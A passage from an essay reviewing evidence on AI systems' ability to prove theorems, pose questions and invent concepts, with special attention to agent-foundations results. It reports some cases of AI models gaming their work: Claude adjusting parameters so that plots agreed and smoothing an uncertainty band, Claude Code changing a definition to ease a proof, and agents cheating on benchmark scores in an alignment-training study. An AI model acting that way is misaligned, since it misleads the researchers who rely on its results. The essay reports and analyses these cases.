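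The best-supported of the major claims concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis says that all the nontrivial zeros have real part one half. The model's 199-page proof shows that none has a real part above 7/8, whereas earlier mathematicians could exclude only a region whose width shrinks to zero. The Lean statement of the result takes nine lines and uses the standard library's definition of the function, which leaves little room for a mismatch with the intended claim. Someone outside OpenAI has repeated the Lean check, and a later paper already builds on the result. But the proof did not come from the usual three-hour procedure, and The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* notes that people edited the write-up to make it easier to read.

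Other major claims are less secure. One 62-page manuscript contains a claimed proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. The proof depends on two other new results from the same release, and nobody had confirmed those results when Leech and colleagues wrote.

### How these proofs compare with those in agent foundations

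| Test | Length of proofs | What people supplied besides the problem | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Proof, February, public models | Human proofs of about 5 pages | A fixed prompt | 2 of 10 | Not reported |
| First Proof, February, OpenAI | The same | Hints, experts' comments, choice of attempts | At least 5 of 10, by OpenAI's count | Not reported |
| First Proof, June | Human proofs of up to 8 pages | A fixed prompt or a harness | Up to 6 of 10 | $117 to $4,799 per system |
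| First Proof, October | Human proofs of up to 12 pages | A fixed prompt or a harness | Up to 9 of 10 | $36 for Astra, $1,888 for ProofCouncil |
| OpenAI, August | About 25 pages on average | Help with the manuscripts | 10 results, failures not reported | About $2,000 |
| OpenAI, October | Up to at least 199 pages | Mostly one prompt | 372 groups from about 4,000 problems | Roughly $100 to $1,000 per result |

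The existence proofs for probabilistic truth and reflective oracles are short enough that either should fit within the page limits of First Proof. The full proofs for logical induction took months to write and are closer in length to the manuscripts of August and October.

The methods are similar too. Most of the AI proofs whose methods referees or commentators have described adapt a known technique to a new setting, as the fixed-point proofs do. Even the zeta manuscript presents its contribution as making two existing methods compatible, although it also proves a new result of the kind number theorists call a sieve. Only 78 of the 372 October groups are counterexamples, so the model was not mainly searching for objects that disprove a conjecture. In agent foundations, the closest match to such a search is the software-aided one that led to PrudentBot.

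A fixed-point proof is easier when the problem statement already contains part of it. If the map is given, the remaining work is to check Kakutani's conditions, which is routine work of the kind the systems do carefully, but someone who starts with only the reflection principle must also think of treating accuracy about oneself as a fixed point. Problem 3 in the second batch required a similar leap to another area of mathematics, and all four systems missed it. The October manuscript on equations in fractions may be a counterexample. Earlier attempts had stalled because nobody could define the whole numbers within the fractions in the way the argument needed, and the model's proof avoids defining them at all. If the proof is correct, the model found a way around a long-standing obstacle in a problem that someone else had stated.

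The systems' most common fault is wrongly treating a step as immediate, and the 2016 solution to the grain of truth problem had a gap of the same kind. A referee who knows the subject can miss such an error, whether a person or a machine wrote the proof. A complete Lean proof would have exposed the gap, because Lean requires a proof of every step.

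## How well AI systems choose questions and definitions

Lean can confirm that a statement is true, but not that it was worth proving. Someone still has to choose the question and define its terms, and there is less evidence on how well AI systems do this than on how well they prove things. That evidence consists of researchers' accounts of their own work, a few experiments, and a handful of AI-generated ideas that mathematicians have since used.

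### Two researchers' accounts

In *Large Language Models in Math*, Pixton (2025), a mathematician at the University of Michigan, found language models helpful for writing code, formatting and searching the literature, but not for proofs. He said the newest models, such as GPT-5-Thinking, were much better at literature searches. Some algebraic geometry had led him to suspect that every finite connected graph has a natural vector space whose dimension is the number of its spanning trees, the ways of joining all its points without a loop. A model suggested several papers, which included exactly what he wanted. But when he asked for proofs, the models used only standard techniques and never seemed to have an idea suited to the problem.

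In August, Pixton (2026) wrote a second note under the same title. He now consults models often, though he doesn't say which ones, and finds them good for checking whether he has missed a simple counterexample or a standard argument. He still estimates that they speed up his research by at most about 15%, because his progress is limited by his own understanding of the mathematics. Many of his problems involve finding a good formula for something, or a nice description of it, and models have some trouble with these. The solver of such a problem has to decide what would count as a good answer.

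In one of his examples, he asked a model to prove a statement using an approach he suggested. The first of the four steps in its proof contained a small observation that was new to him. The other three relied on plausible lemmas with sketchy or incorrect justifications. He spent a few days trying to repair them, then replaced all three steps with a better argument of his own. He also finds that carefully writing out a question for a model often clears up his confusion before he sends it.

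Matthew Schwartz, a physicist at Harvard, reports a much larger gain in *Vibe physics*, an account on Anthropic's website of a project from December 2025. The project concerned the C-parameter, a number that describes the shape of the debris when electrons and positrons collide. The standard approximations break down at one point in its distribution, and Schwartz wanted to correct the prediction there. He chose the problem because the physics was understood in principle and he was confident he could do the calculation himself, so he could check every step.

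Schwartz first asked each leading model for the whole paper in a single prompt, and all of them failed. He then guided Claude Opus 4.5 through a plan of 102 tasks, using only text prompts. Within three days it had produced a draft that looked professional, but when he read it, he found that Claude had adjusted parameters to make the plots agree and had smoothed a band that was supposed to show the uncertainty. The formula on which the rest of the paper depended was also wrong, because Claude had taken it from a different physical system without modifying it. Schwartz needed hours to confirm this error, but Claude corrected the formula once he told it which part to derive again.

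The paper took two weeks, and Schwartz estimates that it would have taken him three to five months without AI. He concludes that models are creative but lack taste, the sense of which directions might lead somewhere, and that they "have no clue what an interesting problem is yet". He picked the problem himself, so the project can't test that claim, which he bases on his wider experience with models.

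The difference between Schwartz's tenfold gain and Pixton's 15% gain is more likely due to the kind of work than to the models, since Pixton was presumably using newer ones. Schwartz had a long calculation with an established method, and he knew which checks a correct answer must pass. Pixton often uses models for narrow side questions that come up while he is thinking about something more important, and he suspects that many of them are the wrong questions.

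### The same model with and without a score

Two studies published in the summer of 2026 gave Claude Opus 4.8 research to do, with very different results. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) took questions from two unpublished machine-learning papers. One was how language models' personas are structured and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that works on tables of data is given data unlike what it was built for. An agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to rented processors for each question. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agents' papers as conference submissions, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

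The agents did all the engineering and ran hundreds of experiments. Their first hypotheses were reasonable and resembled the authors' own early ideas, but the agents did badly at interpreting early results. The agent working on personas had set aside 42 hours to explore three methods, but settled on one after five hours. The other agent rejected six approaches within fourteen hours based on weak tests, then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

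Each agent could also send drafts to an AI reviewer. The reviewer never accepted a draft, and it raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither abandoned its approach and started again, although both finished with more than half of their model budget unused. A repeat of the second experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same faults.

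The study covers only two questions, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. The agents also had to submit something, which may have encouraged them to write up negative results. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. They have published the reviews so that others can check their interpretation.

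In the other study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked agents to train ten known faults out of small models, as part of an Anthropic fellowship programme. The faults included deception and sycophancy (the habit of agreeing with a user who is wrong). Each fault had three to five benchmarks, and a method's score measured how far it moved the model towards perfect results on all of them. Five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed methods, trained the model for about half an hour each time, and posted their scores on a shared leaderboard.

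For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers contributed 30 ideas, which covered seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after about six hours on average. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score, while the researchers closed 20%. However, the comparison favored the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, and the agents' result is the best of about 150 attempts, so it partly reflects luck.

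| | Kirgis and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Answer the question of an unpublished paper | Train a model out of a known fault |
| How the agents judged their ideas | Experiments they designed, AI reviews | Scores on fixed benchmarks |
| Approaches tried | Six on one question, one of three planned on the other | About 150 methods per fault |
| Result | Two rejections | Better than the best human idea on seven faults out of seven |

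A score lets an agent succeed without good judgement about which ideas are promising. If one proposal in fifty is good, a batch of 150 independent proposals will contain at least one good one about 95% of the time, and the agent can identify it from the leaderboard. The agents' actual proposals were much less varied. On sycophancy, 98% of them followed the same method from a 2023 paper. But the agents also used the scores to decide when to change methods, and on two of the faults they switched to another type of training once it performed better.

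Kirgis and colleagues' agents had no leaderboard to show which of two poor attempts came closer. When an experiment failed, the agents had to work out whether the hypothesis was wrong or the test was too weak. Their AI reviewer could not settle this, because it rejected every draft and so gave them little guidance.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether starting from a researcher's idea would help the agents. Thirty runs that began from one did about as well as thirty in which the agents chose their own direction. This fits the explanation, since an agent loses little time on a poor starting point if it can test another idea within the hour.

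The studies differ in other ways that might account for some of the gap. The first set the standard of a leading conference, while the second only asked the agents to beat ideas that nobody had been able to revise. The benchmark experiments were also short and cheap. The agents in the second study did not have to decide what to measure, because people had already chosen the faults and benchmarks that together served as the criterion. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that where a fault has no benchmark, their agents "have nothing to hill-climb against".

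### Conjectures and concepts from AI systems

A system that makes conjectures has to produce the question as well as the answer. *LLM Framework for Discovering Major Mathematical Conjectures* (2026) observes that most earlier systems aimed to construct explicit objects, such as counterexamples, rather than to select problems with good taste.

*PatternMiner* (2026) describes a method closer to how mathematicians find conjectures. A language model trains small, specialised models on a narrow mathematical task, then looks for patterns in how they solve it. It states a pattern as a conjecture, searches for counterexamples, and uses any it finds to refine the conjecture and train the next small model. It can attempt a proof at any point. Soon after the paper was submitted, an OpenAI system proved an existing conjecture that included one of the paper's results.

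Definitions are harder to test. *Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system* (2026) sets its system the task of formulating two definitions of the Euler characteristic and relating them. For a solid with flat faces, this is the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces, so a cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. A system that arrived at both definitions unaided would have done something that took mathematicians a long time. But the designers knew the concept was useful before they built the system, so the task doesn't show whether it could recognise a useful concept that nobody had yet defined. In April 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman) still described the autonomous discovery of new concepts as a hope.

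The best example so far of mathematicians adopting an AI system's idea concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers, such as the primes, in which no member divides another. Paul Erdős measured the size of such a set by summing 1/(a log a) over its members a. In 1966 he and two colleagues conjectured that if all the members are large, the sum can be at most slightly above 1. Before 2026 the best proven limit was about 1.399.

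In *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains*, Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues (2026) prove the conjecture by a method that output from GPT-5.4 Pro suggested:

1. Start from a number n and divide it by a random prime power that divides it, giving each power of a prime p the probability log p / log n. From 12, one can divide by 2, 4 or 3, with probabilities of about 0.28, 0.28 and 0.44.
2. Repeat this with the result. Every number in the chain divides the numbers before it.
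3. The chain can therefore hit at most one member of a primitive set, so the members' probabilities of being hit add up to at most 1.
4. A suitable version of the chain hits each member a with probability at least about 1/(a log a), so these terms can't add up to much more than 1.

Researchers seem to have overlooked this method since Erdős's first major paper on the subject in 1935. Terence Tao and seven co-authors named the chain, generalised it and used it to settle several other questions, including a revised version of a conjecture long seen as unifying the area. George Lowther, who was not a co-author, proved that a natural set of weights for the chain exists, as Tao had conjectured. Other people did therefore use the idea in further theory, but the model had produced it while working on a stated problem, from ingredients that number theorists already knew, and people recognised how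 widely it applied.

In another case, from May 2026, an internal OpenAI model reframed a problem posed by Erdős. He had conjectured that among n points in the plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can grow only slightly faster than n. The model found a counterexample, which Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) simplified and discussed in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*. Erdős's best arrangement was a square grid, which corresponds to a simple extension of the whole numbers. The model built its arrangements from number systems of increasing degree, a measure of their complexity. In its reasoning, it had suggested that a very high degree might be "not just an annoyance but a source of possible counterexamples".

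Most experts had probably believed the conjecture. But Alon and colleagues trace the main ideas of the disproof to earlier work by number theorists, and coding theorists had used similar number systems to build lattices. The new idea was to let the degree grow without limit. Will Sawin, one of Alon's co-authors, found a simpler version after reading the model's proof.

### Whether concept-making is a separate ability

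Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a co-author of "Logical Induction", thinks that proving something new is a much weaker sign of general ability than devising a concept that other mathematicians then use. He compares mathematical research to programming, which includes both routine changes to a website and the invention of a new algorithm, where success at the first is little evidence of ability at the second. He thinks an AI system can make many gains by applying a known idea to a problem where nobody happened to have tried it. The unit-distance disproof, though important, is arguably one of these gains.

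He has said he would be surprised if mathematicians began to take many concepts directly from the reasoning of language models and build theory on them. The von Mangoldt chain is such a concept, or close to one, but it is only one example. He also allows that some concepts might be interesting to mathematicians and still easy for AI systems to find. This qualification is reasonable, but it makes his position harder to test, because he could discount further examples as easy to find.

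Gangloff (2026) makes a more detailed case for a similar view in *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity*. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, two Google DeepMind systems, propose candidates and keep those that score well, but the problem statement fixes in advance what type of object they are looking for. Turing, by contrast, first had to see that mathematics could define what a human clerk does when following rules. He was not choosing from a list of possible definitions of computation. Gangloff thinks language models lack a way to notice which practice is worth turning into an object of study. He doesn't attribute the difficulty to a lack of information, since they have probably read more about how mathematicians work than any person has.

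The opposing view is that devising concepts is a kind of search, in which someone proposes a definition, sees how many good theorems follow from it, and keeps it or drops it. Gangloff calls this a partial answer to his argument, but objects that one can score a definition this way only after somebody has proposed it. He also acknowledges that his central premise, that current systems only recombine and search among existing ideas, is a conjecture based on what they have produced so far.

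That premise looks weakest for general language models. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve search for a fixed type of object because their designers built them to. A model that writes out its reasoning has no such restriction, and OpenAI's model moved from plane geometry to high-degree number systems without being told to. Recombining existing ideas can also produce excellent concepts. One of Gangloff's own examples is entropy, which Andrey Kolmogorov and Yakov Sinai took from physics and redefined to distinguish abstract systems that change over time. Garrabrant's criterion for logical induction also combined already published ideas.

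A system that can recombine ideas will still produce far more bad combinations than good ones, so it needs a way to select among them. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) offers some evidence that a score could help. It measures interest by what mathematicians single out in their papers and in libraries of formal proofs. Information available in advance predicts these choices about as well as a language-model judge does, and the two complement each other. Mathematicians' preferences are also largely shared across subfields.

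Such a score would risk falling to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being useful once people aim at it. Tao warned in a 2026 lecture, quoted by Gangloff, that AI mathematics is particularly vulnerable to this. Chen and colleagues saw a mild form of it in their study, where 2.4% of the agents' methods involved cheating, mostly by training the same model again in the hope of a better score by chance.

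A score for theorems also doesn't directly apply to a new definition, because its value becomes clear only after someone has proved things with it. AI that can prove theorems quickly could shorten that wait considerably, by trying many definitions and comparing what follows from each. By Gangloff's argument, though, the system would still need to decide what kind of thing to define.

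## Which steps in these discoveries current AI could have performed

General tests of mathematical ability leave out much of the work that agent foundations requires, so reports from people who have tried AI on that work are especially useful. Only a few exist so far, and they seem at first to disagree.

### What researchers in the field report

In an online discussion that began in March 2026, someone asked how people were using AI for agent foundations and similar theory. One theorist, whose colleague tries to give a language model a task about once a day, answered that models worked best as an improved search engine for known facts. They often wrote useful code and occasionally completed a technically dense but conceptually simple proof. The theorist said they were almost always useless for anything novel, because they strung together relevant-sounding words that made no sense. Another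 participant later asked whether Anthropic's Claude Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were any different. This participant had noticed no significant difference but had become lazy about testing. A researcher who was still testing both models had so far found them better at what earlier models already did fairly well.

Resolution, a nonprofit started in 2026 by researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute and the research group Timaeus, is more hopeful. It wants to automate much of the theory needed to make very capable AI safe. Its founders argue that frontier systems can now make "nontrivial theoretical progress", and repeated this when Resolution announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Of this, $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the work needs.

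The two views conflict less than they seem to. Resolution's main mathematical example, the unit-distance counterexample, answered a question Erdős had already stated, while the theorist mostly wanted help with ideas nobody had yet formalised. Resolution's founders also write that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that models lack the judgement of the best human researchers. They plan to rely on people for that judgement.

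Garrabrant and Demski, two of the people behind logical induction, are on Resolution's new agent foundations team and will now try using AI on similar problems. The team's current projects concern concepts, trust and the foundations of game theory. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen lists access to AI as one reason for joining, but says it isn't clear how much this will speed up the team's research.

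### AI-written problems and a gap in a published proof

*Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) invites mathematicians to work on open problems in the subject. One night in July 2026, while Levine slept, Claude Fable wrote about 200 pages of such problems. Levine then had GPT-5.6 Sol check whether each problem was open, well posed and plausibly relevant to AI safety. The problems that passed became the starting point for a public collection, also called Math for AI Safety.

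The first problem in the collection, based on Löb's theorem, is how many symbols the shortest proof of P might need if the shortest proof of □P → P has k symbols. An answer would help show how much searching two FairBots must do before they cooperate. The problem is precise and sensible, but it quantifies an existing theorem and requires no new concept. Since another model did the checking, the collection also doesn't yet show that AI systems can pick problems that advance the field.

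While checking this problem, Sol found a gap in the published proof of Critch's 2019 theorem on limited proof searches and proposed a repair. Critch then corrected the theorem's hypothesis, seven years after the paper appeared in a leading logic journal.

### A theorem about two programs, checked in Lean

The best example of AI contributing to a new result in the field also concerns cooperation between programs. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, had asked what happens when two particular programs with the same search limit meet. DupocBot is FairBot with a limit, so it defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, answered the question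 with an argument from symmetry:

1. Exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" throughout DupocBot's code turns it into CupodBot.
2. The proof system treats the symbols for the two moves alike, so exchanging them turns any proof into another proof of the same length.
3. A proof that CupodBot cooperates therefore becomes an equally long proof that DupocBot defects. The two programs are looking for exactly these proofs, so their searches succeed or fail together.
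4. If both searches succeeded, DupocBot would have a proof that CupodBot cooperates, yet CupodBot would defect. The system proves only true statements, so both searches must fail.
5. DupocBot therefore defects and CupodBot cooperates.

The answer depends partly on the choice of proof system, because a system that wrote one move as 0 and the other as 1 would not treat them alike. Two other matches among the eight programs in the main analysis remain open and depend on an unsolved problem about how long a proof must be to show that a search for a contradiction fails.

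AI agents built on Claude wrote most of the 159,000 lines of Lean behind these results in about two months. People designed the definitions, the theorem statements and the overall structure. Exchanging the two moves is one of those definitions, so the main idea probably came from a person. A related project, *Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, measures more directly what agents can prove in this area. People had already proved 45 theorems by hand about matches between nine programs, and the agents independently reproved 40 of them.

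Neither project tested whether AI can supply good definitions. Manifund's *formalizing mathematical ai safety research in lean* is a funding proposal from a mathematician who wants to write definitions and statements without AI and have AI write most of the proofs. The mathematician had seen Anthropic's Claude Code change a definition to make a theorem easier to prove, and thought the field lacked good definitions and conjectures more than it lacked proofs. A commenter on *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* also thought many of the field's problems were ill-defined. Logical counterfactuals, for example, require philosophical progress before anyone can list the properties a solution should have.

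### Sixteen steps, graded

Current models were probably trained on the papers on these discoveries, so asking one to repeat a step would mostly test recall. The grades below are therefore judgements based on comparable work. Each grade is for a leading system of late 2026 that is given what the researcher knew just before the step, can make many attempts, and gets no hints from anyone who knows the result.

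"Likely" means AI systems have done very similar work, or the step is a routine calculation or search. "Uncertain" means the evidence conflicts or covers only part of the step. "No evidence" means nobody has shown an AI system doing anything similar, which doesn't prove that AI couldn't do the step.

| Result | Step | Starting point | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Löbian cooperation | Proving that two FairBots cooperate | FairBot's definition, Löb's theorem | Likely |
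| Löbian cooperation | Finding PrudentBot | Modal agents, LaVictoire's requirements | Likely |
| Löbian cooperation | Restricting the players to modal agents | Earlier posts by Slepnev and Nisan | Uncertain |
| Probabilistic truth | Applying Kakutani's theorem | The reflection principle, advice to look for a fixed point | Likely |
| Probabilistic truth | Treating accuracy about oneself as a fixed point | Tarski's theorem, the wish to replace truth with probability | Uncertain |
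| Reflective oracles | Choosing as a goal a version of AIXI that can model its equals | AIXI, Christiano's reflection principle | No evidence |
| Reflective oracles | Finding the gap in the 2016 solution to the grain of truth problem | The 2016 paper | Likely |
| Logical induction | Dropping the 2013 proposal | The proposal | Uncertain |
| Logical induction | Setting the Benford test | A conversation about late digits of π | Uncertain |
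| Logical induction | Seeing two goals as cases of one condition on gamblers | The two goals | No evidence |
| Logical induction | Restricting gamblers to continuous strategies | The condition on gamblers | Likely |
| Logical induction | Proving that unexploitable prices exist | The finished criterion | Likely |
| Infra-Bayesianism | Deriving the update rule | Maximin, the demand for dynamic consistency | Likely |
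| Power-seeking theorems | Asking why random goals prevent damage | Turner's penalty method | No evidence |
| Power-seeking theorems | Defining power by attainable value | The informal idea of power | Uncertain |
| Power-seeking theorems | Counting permutations of goals | Theorems for independent rewards, habryka's objection | Uncertain |

### Proofs, searches and corrections

The proof that two FairBots cooperate takes only a few lines, but its conclusion surprises people. When Critch, Dennis and Russell described DupocBot playing itself to computer science graduate students, most guessed that it would defect, even after a few minutes' discussion. An AI system might also guess wrong, but Lean would reject any faulty proof it wrote. The 40 theorems that agents reproved are of the same type as this one.

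PrudentBot is the easiest construction to reproduce, because it consists of two short provability tests joined by "and". A program could list small formulas like this, play each against CooperateBot, DefectBot, FairBot and itself, and keep those that meet LaVictoire's requirements. According to Arbital's *Modal combat*, how two such agents play can be computed quickly. The group already had software for this in 2013, and even the theorist who found models useless for new ideas said that models had sped up coding dramatically. The search would have to include tests of how an opponent treats a third program, which is an obvious choice once someone has defined modal agents.

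The existence proofs for probabilistic truth and logical induction both apply a known fixed-point theorem. For probabilistic truth, a system told to look for a fixed point would have to choose the map and check Kakutani's conditions. For logical induction, it would also have to think of combining the traders into one firm, but Garrabrant and Taylor found the core of the proof in only a day. GPT-6 Astra's results in the October round of First Proof suggest that it could produce arguments of this kind.

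Before proving that such prices exist, a system would have to notice that no market can satisfy the condition if gamblers may switch abruptly from buying to selling. The sentence about its own price is a counterexample, and AI systems are good at finding such counterexamples. All four systems found one for problem 7 in First Proof's June round. The system could then restrict gamblers to continuous strategies. That would be changing a definition to make the proof work, which is what worried the mathematician on Manifund. Here it would be the right move, as long as the system announced the change and checked that the weaker condition still implied both of Garrabrant's goals.

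Finding the gap in the grain of truth solution is much like what Sol did with Critch's theorem. In both cases, a published proof had an error that went uncorrected for years. Sol's discovery is a single success, so it doesn't show how often models report errors that aren't there. Constructing the missing strategy, as Wyeth and colleagues did in 2025, would be harder than noticing that it was missing.

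Once someone requires dynamic consistency, the infra-Bayesian update rule can be derived by calculation. The calculation identifies two numbers that an ordinary update discards but the agent needs to keep. An AI system could also have found an equivalent rule that Gilboa and Schmeidler had already published, and the theorists say models are best at finding known results. This grade covers only the rule, because there is much less evidence about whether AI would have required dynamic consistency or built a general theory from it.

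### Steps where the evidence conflicts

The central step in the work on probabilistic truth was to treat accuracy about oneself as a fixed point. The best argument that AI could have found this step is that requiring an assignment to be accurate about itself nearly describes a fixed point already, Nash had made this kind of argument famous long before, and a system can try many theorems quickly. But logicians had worked on Tarski's problem for decades without taking this route. In First Proof's second round, all four systems missed a similar connection to another area of mathematics, even though people had stated the problem for them. A system starting from Tarski's theorem would also have had to think of allowing a margin of error, since no assignment can be certain of its own exact values.

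It is less clear whether current AI could have thought to restrict the players to modal agents. Nisan's post had already treated players as formulas, and provability logic is a standard subject. Given the goal of predicting matches between programs, a model might well have suggested combining the two. But the restriction excludes CliqueBot and most other programs, so someone had to judge that the remaining agents were still interesting, which no proof or benchmark could have confirmed in advance.

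Dropping the 2013 proposal required finding a flaw and deciding what to do about it. A current AI system could probably have found the flaw, because a small example is enough to show that learning A → B can wrongly lower the probability of B. Whether it would then have dropped the proposal is harder to predict. Kirgis and colleagues' agents never started again, even though an AI reviewer rejected every draft. However, those agents never received a clear refutation, and Chen and colleagues' agents did change methods when their scores justified it. Violating a basic law of probability is a very clear reason to drop a proposal, but a system might still have tried to patch it, much as Kirgis and colleagues' agents narrowed their claims.

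Fable's open problems are the best evidence that AI could have come up with the Benford test. A model that can write pages of well-posed questions could probably turn a conversation about digits of π into a test of whether a program's probabilities match known frequencies. It could also have noticed that a programmer might cheat by building in the answer, and made the test more general. But Garrabrant used the test to reject six months of attempts, and nobody has shown that an AI-written criterion can guide a research programme in this way. A model might have listed the Benford test among fifty others with no reason to choose it.

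Turner's definition of power as average attainable value raises a similar problem. Averaging the best achievable result over many goals is a natural way to write down the informal idea, and most leading models could probably produce a formula much like his. But producing a formula is only part of choosing a definition, and we can't say whether an AI would have chosen well when people don't agree that Turner did. Turner himself objected to his formula, and critics still dispute his framework.

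Turner's later decision to count permutations had a clearer target, because habryka had objected that the results depended on a particular distribution over goals. An AI told to remove that dependence could have tried symmetry, a standard tool, and the proof that pairs goals by swapping their rewards is then short. However, Turner also changed the question from how probable it is that an agent seeks power to how many permutations of its goals would make it seek power. Turner needed about three attempts over a year. An AI might have proved a result for a somewhat wider class of distributions and reported that as the answer.

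### Steps without supporting evidence

The strongest argument that AI could have found the condition on gamblers is that Garrabrant had already stated both goals precisely. Dutch-book arguments and a learning algorithm based on markets had also been published, and an AI system could have tried hundreds of conditions to see which implied both goals. GPT-5.4 Pro's method for primitive sets shows that a model can produce an idea that applies well beyond the problem it was given.

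But GPT-5.4 Pro produced that idea while trying to prove a conjecture, and Tao and his co-authors saw how widely it applied. Garrabrant wanted an algorithm and had no stated claim about gamblers to prove. He recognised that a condition nobody had asked for was better than the two goals he had set himself. An AI system would come close to this step if it were given two criteria and proposed a third that implied both, and researchers then built a theory on the third, but there is no known case of this.

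The other two steps without evidence are choices of problem. Fallenstein decided that AIXI should be able to model its equals, and Turner decided to find out why preserving random goals prevents damage that people care about. A model asked for ten follow-up questions to Turner's 2019 paper on side effects might well include his. But Turner also had to choose that question over the others and keep working on it while his theorems were still too narrow. Most tests of AI give the system a question to answer. One of Kirgis and colleagues' agents stopped exploring alternatives long before it had planned to. Levine's collection could eventually provide better evidence, if mathematicians solve some of Fable's problems and find that the answers matter.

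## How the histories could be made into a fair test of AI systems

We could replace these judgements with measurements by giving an AI system the researcher's starting point and seeing what it finds. This wouldn't be a fair test of current models, because their training data contains the answers (a problem called contamination). A model's written reasoning wouldn't show whether it was recalling the answer, because the model can reproduce a train of thought it has read, such as Garrabrant's account, as easily as a theorem.

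Telling a model to ignore part of what it learned in training doesn't seem to work either. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, prompted leading models to write as if in an earlier period, and found the results unconvincing. Depending on the model, up to 20% of the texts contained disclaimers, such as that the writer was not familiar with something "as of 1914". The experiment tested prose rather than mathematics, but it gives little reason to trust that a model told to ignore a theorem will do so.

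### Models trained only on old text

The most direct remedy is to train a model only on text written before the discovery. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as wanting to train a system on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He would consider a system that succeeded to be artificial general intelligence.

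The choice of cutoff year matters a great deal. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) argues that language models have no way to leap from experience to new basic assumptions. But he concedes that a model could probably derive general relativity if given Einstein's assumptions, according to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*. Einstein published one of these assumptions in 1907, that gravity and acceleration are indistinguishable within a small region. The training data of a model with a 1911 cutoff could therefore already contain part of the leap, though the model would still have to describe gravity as the curvature of space and time.

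Several groups have built models whose training data stops at an early date. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) compared some of them on easy school science questions, where guessing would get about a quarter right. Parameters are the numbers in a model that training adjusts, and their count is a rough measure of the model's size.

| Model | Latest text | Parameters | Correct answers |
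|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.2 billion | 30% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 37% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 56% |
| Qwen3-4B, a small modern model | 2025 | 4 billion | 77% |

These models are far too weak to be tested on discoveries. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) gave their models examples of computer programs and asked for new ones. All the correct answers were single lines or small changes to an example. In one of the better answers, talkie turned a cipher's encoding program into a decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. If such a model failed to find logical induction, its failure would not be evidence about the leading systems of 2026.

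Old text is scarce, and much of it contains scanning errors. Levine and colleagues found that, with the same amount of computing, models trained on conventionally scanned text achieved only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions. They planned to release a larger model, comparable to GPT-3 from 2020, in the summer of 2026.

Later knowledge can also leak into the training data. Training on period text, which Underwood and colleagues called the only method guaranteed to be free of anachronism, keeps it out only if the documents are dated correctly. Despite its 1930 cutoff, talkie can give some details of the Second World War and the United Nations. Luo and colleagues traced TypewriterLM's information about the 1964 Civil Rights Act to a series of volumes that began before 1913, because their filter had applied the series' starting date to every volume. The model card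 *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* describes a separate version of GPT-1900, needed because the standard one had been trained on some text from after 1900.

Leaks are hard to measure in a weak model. When Luo and colleagues asked TypewriterLM about historical events, its best version recalled only 6% of those before its cutoff and 0.1% of those after it. The 0.1% is evidence against leaks only to the extent that the model would have recalled later events if its training data had included them. A low average is also not enough for a test of discovery, since a single leaked page could contain the answer.

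Leaks also come from the further training that teaches a model to answer questions. Levine and colleagues used a modern Claude model to judge talkie's answers, and an earlier version of talkie wrote in lists after this training, like a modern website.

A test based on logical induction needs a model with a training cutoff of about January 2016. Luo and colleagues mention families of models with yearly cutoffs from 2000 to 2024, but the largest of these models has only 4 billion parameters. A developer could train a much larger one, because far more digital text exists from before 2016 than from before 1913. Teaching it to reason without help from newer models would be harder. The developer could reward it for proofs that the proof checker Lean accepts, using only problems stated before 2016, since learning whether a proof passed would not expose the model to later ideas. But the project could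 cost as much as training a leading model, and the resulting model would have few other uses.

### Disguises, unpublished results and open problems

Disguising the problem by changing its terms and setting is an easier remedy, but it offers little protection in mathematics. Abouzaid and colleagues observe that leading systems are very good at translating mathematical questions from one form to another, and a system would use the same skill to recognize the original problem.

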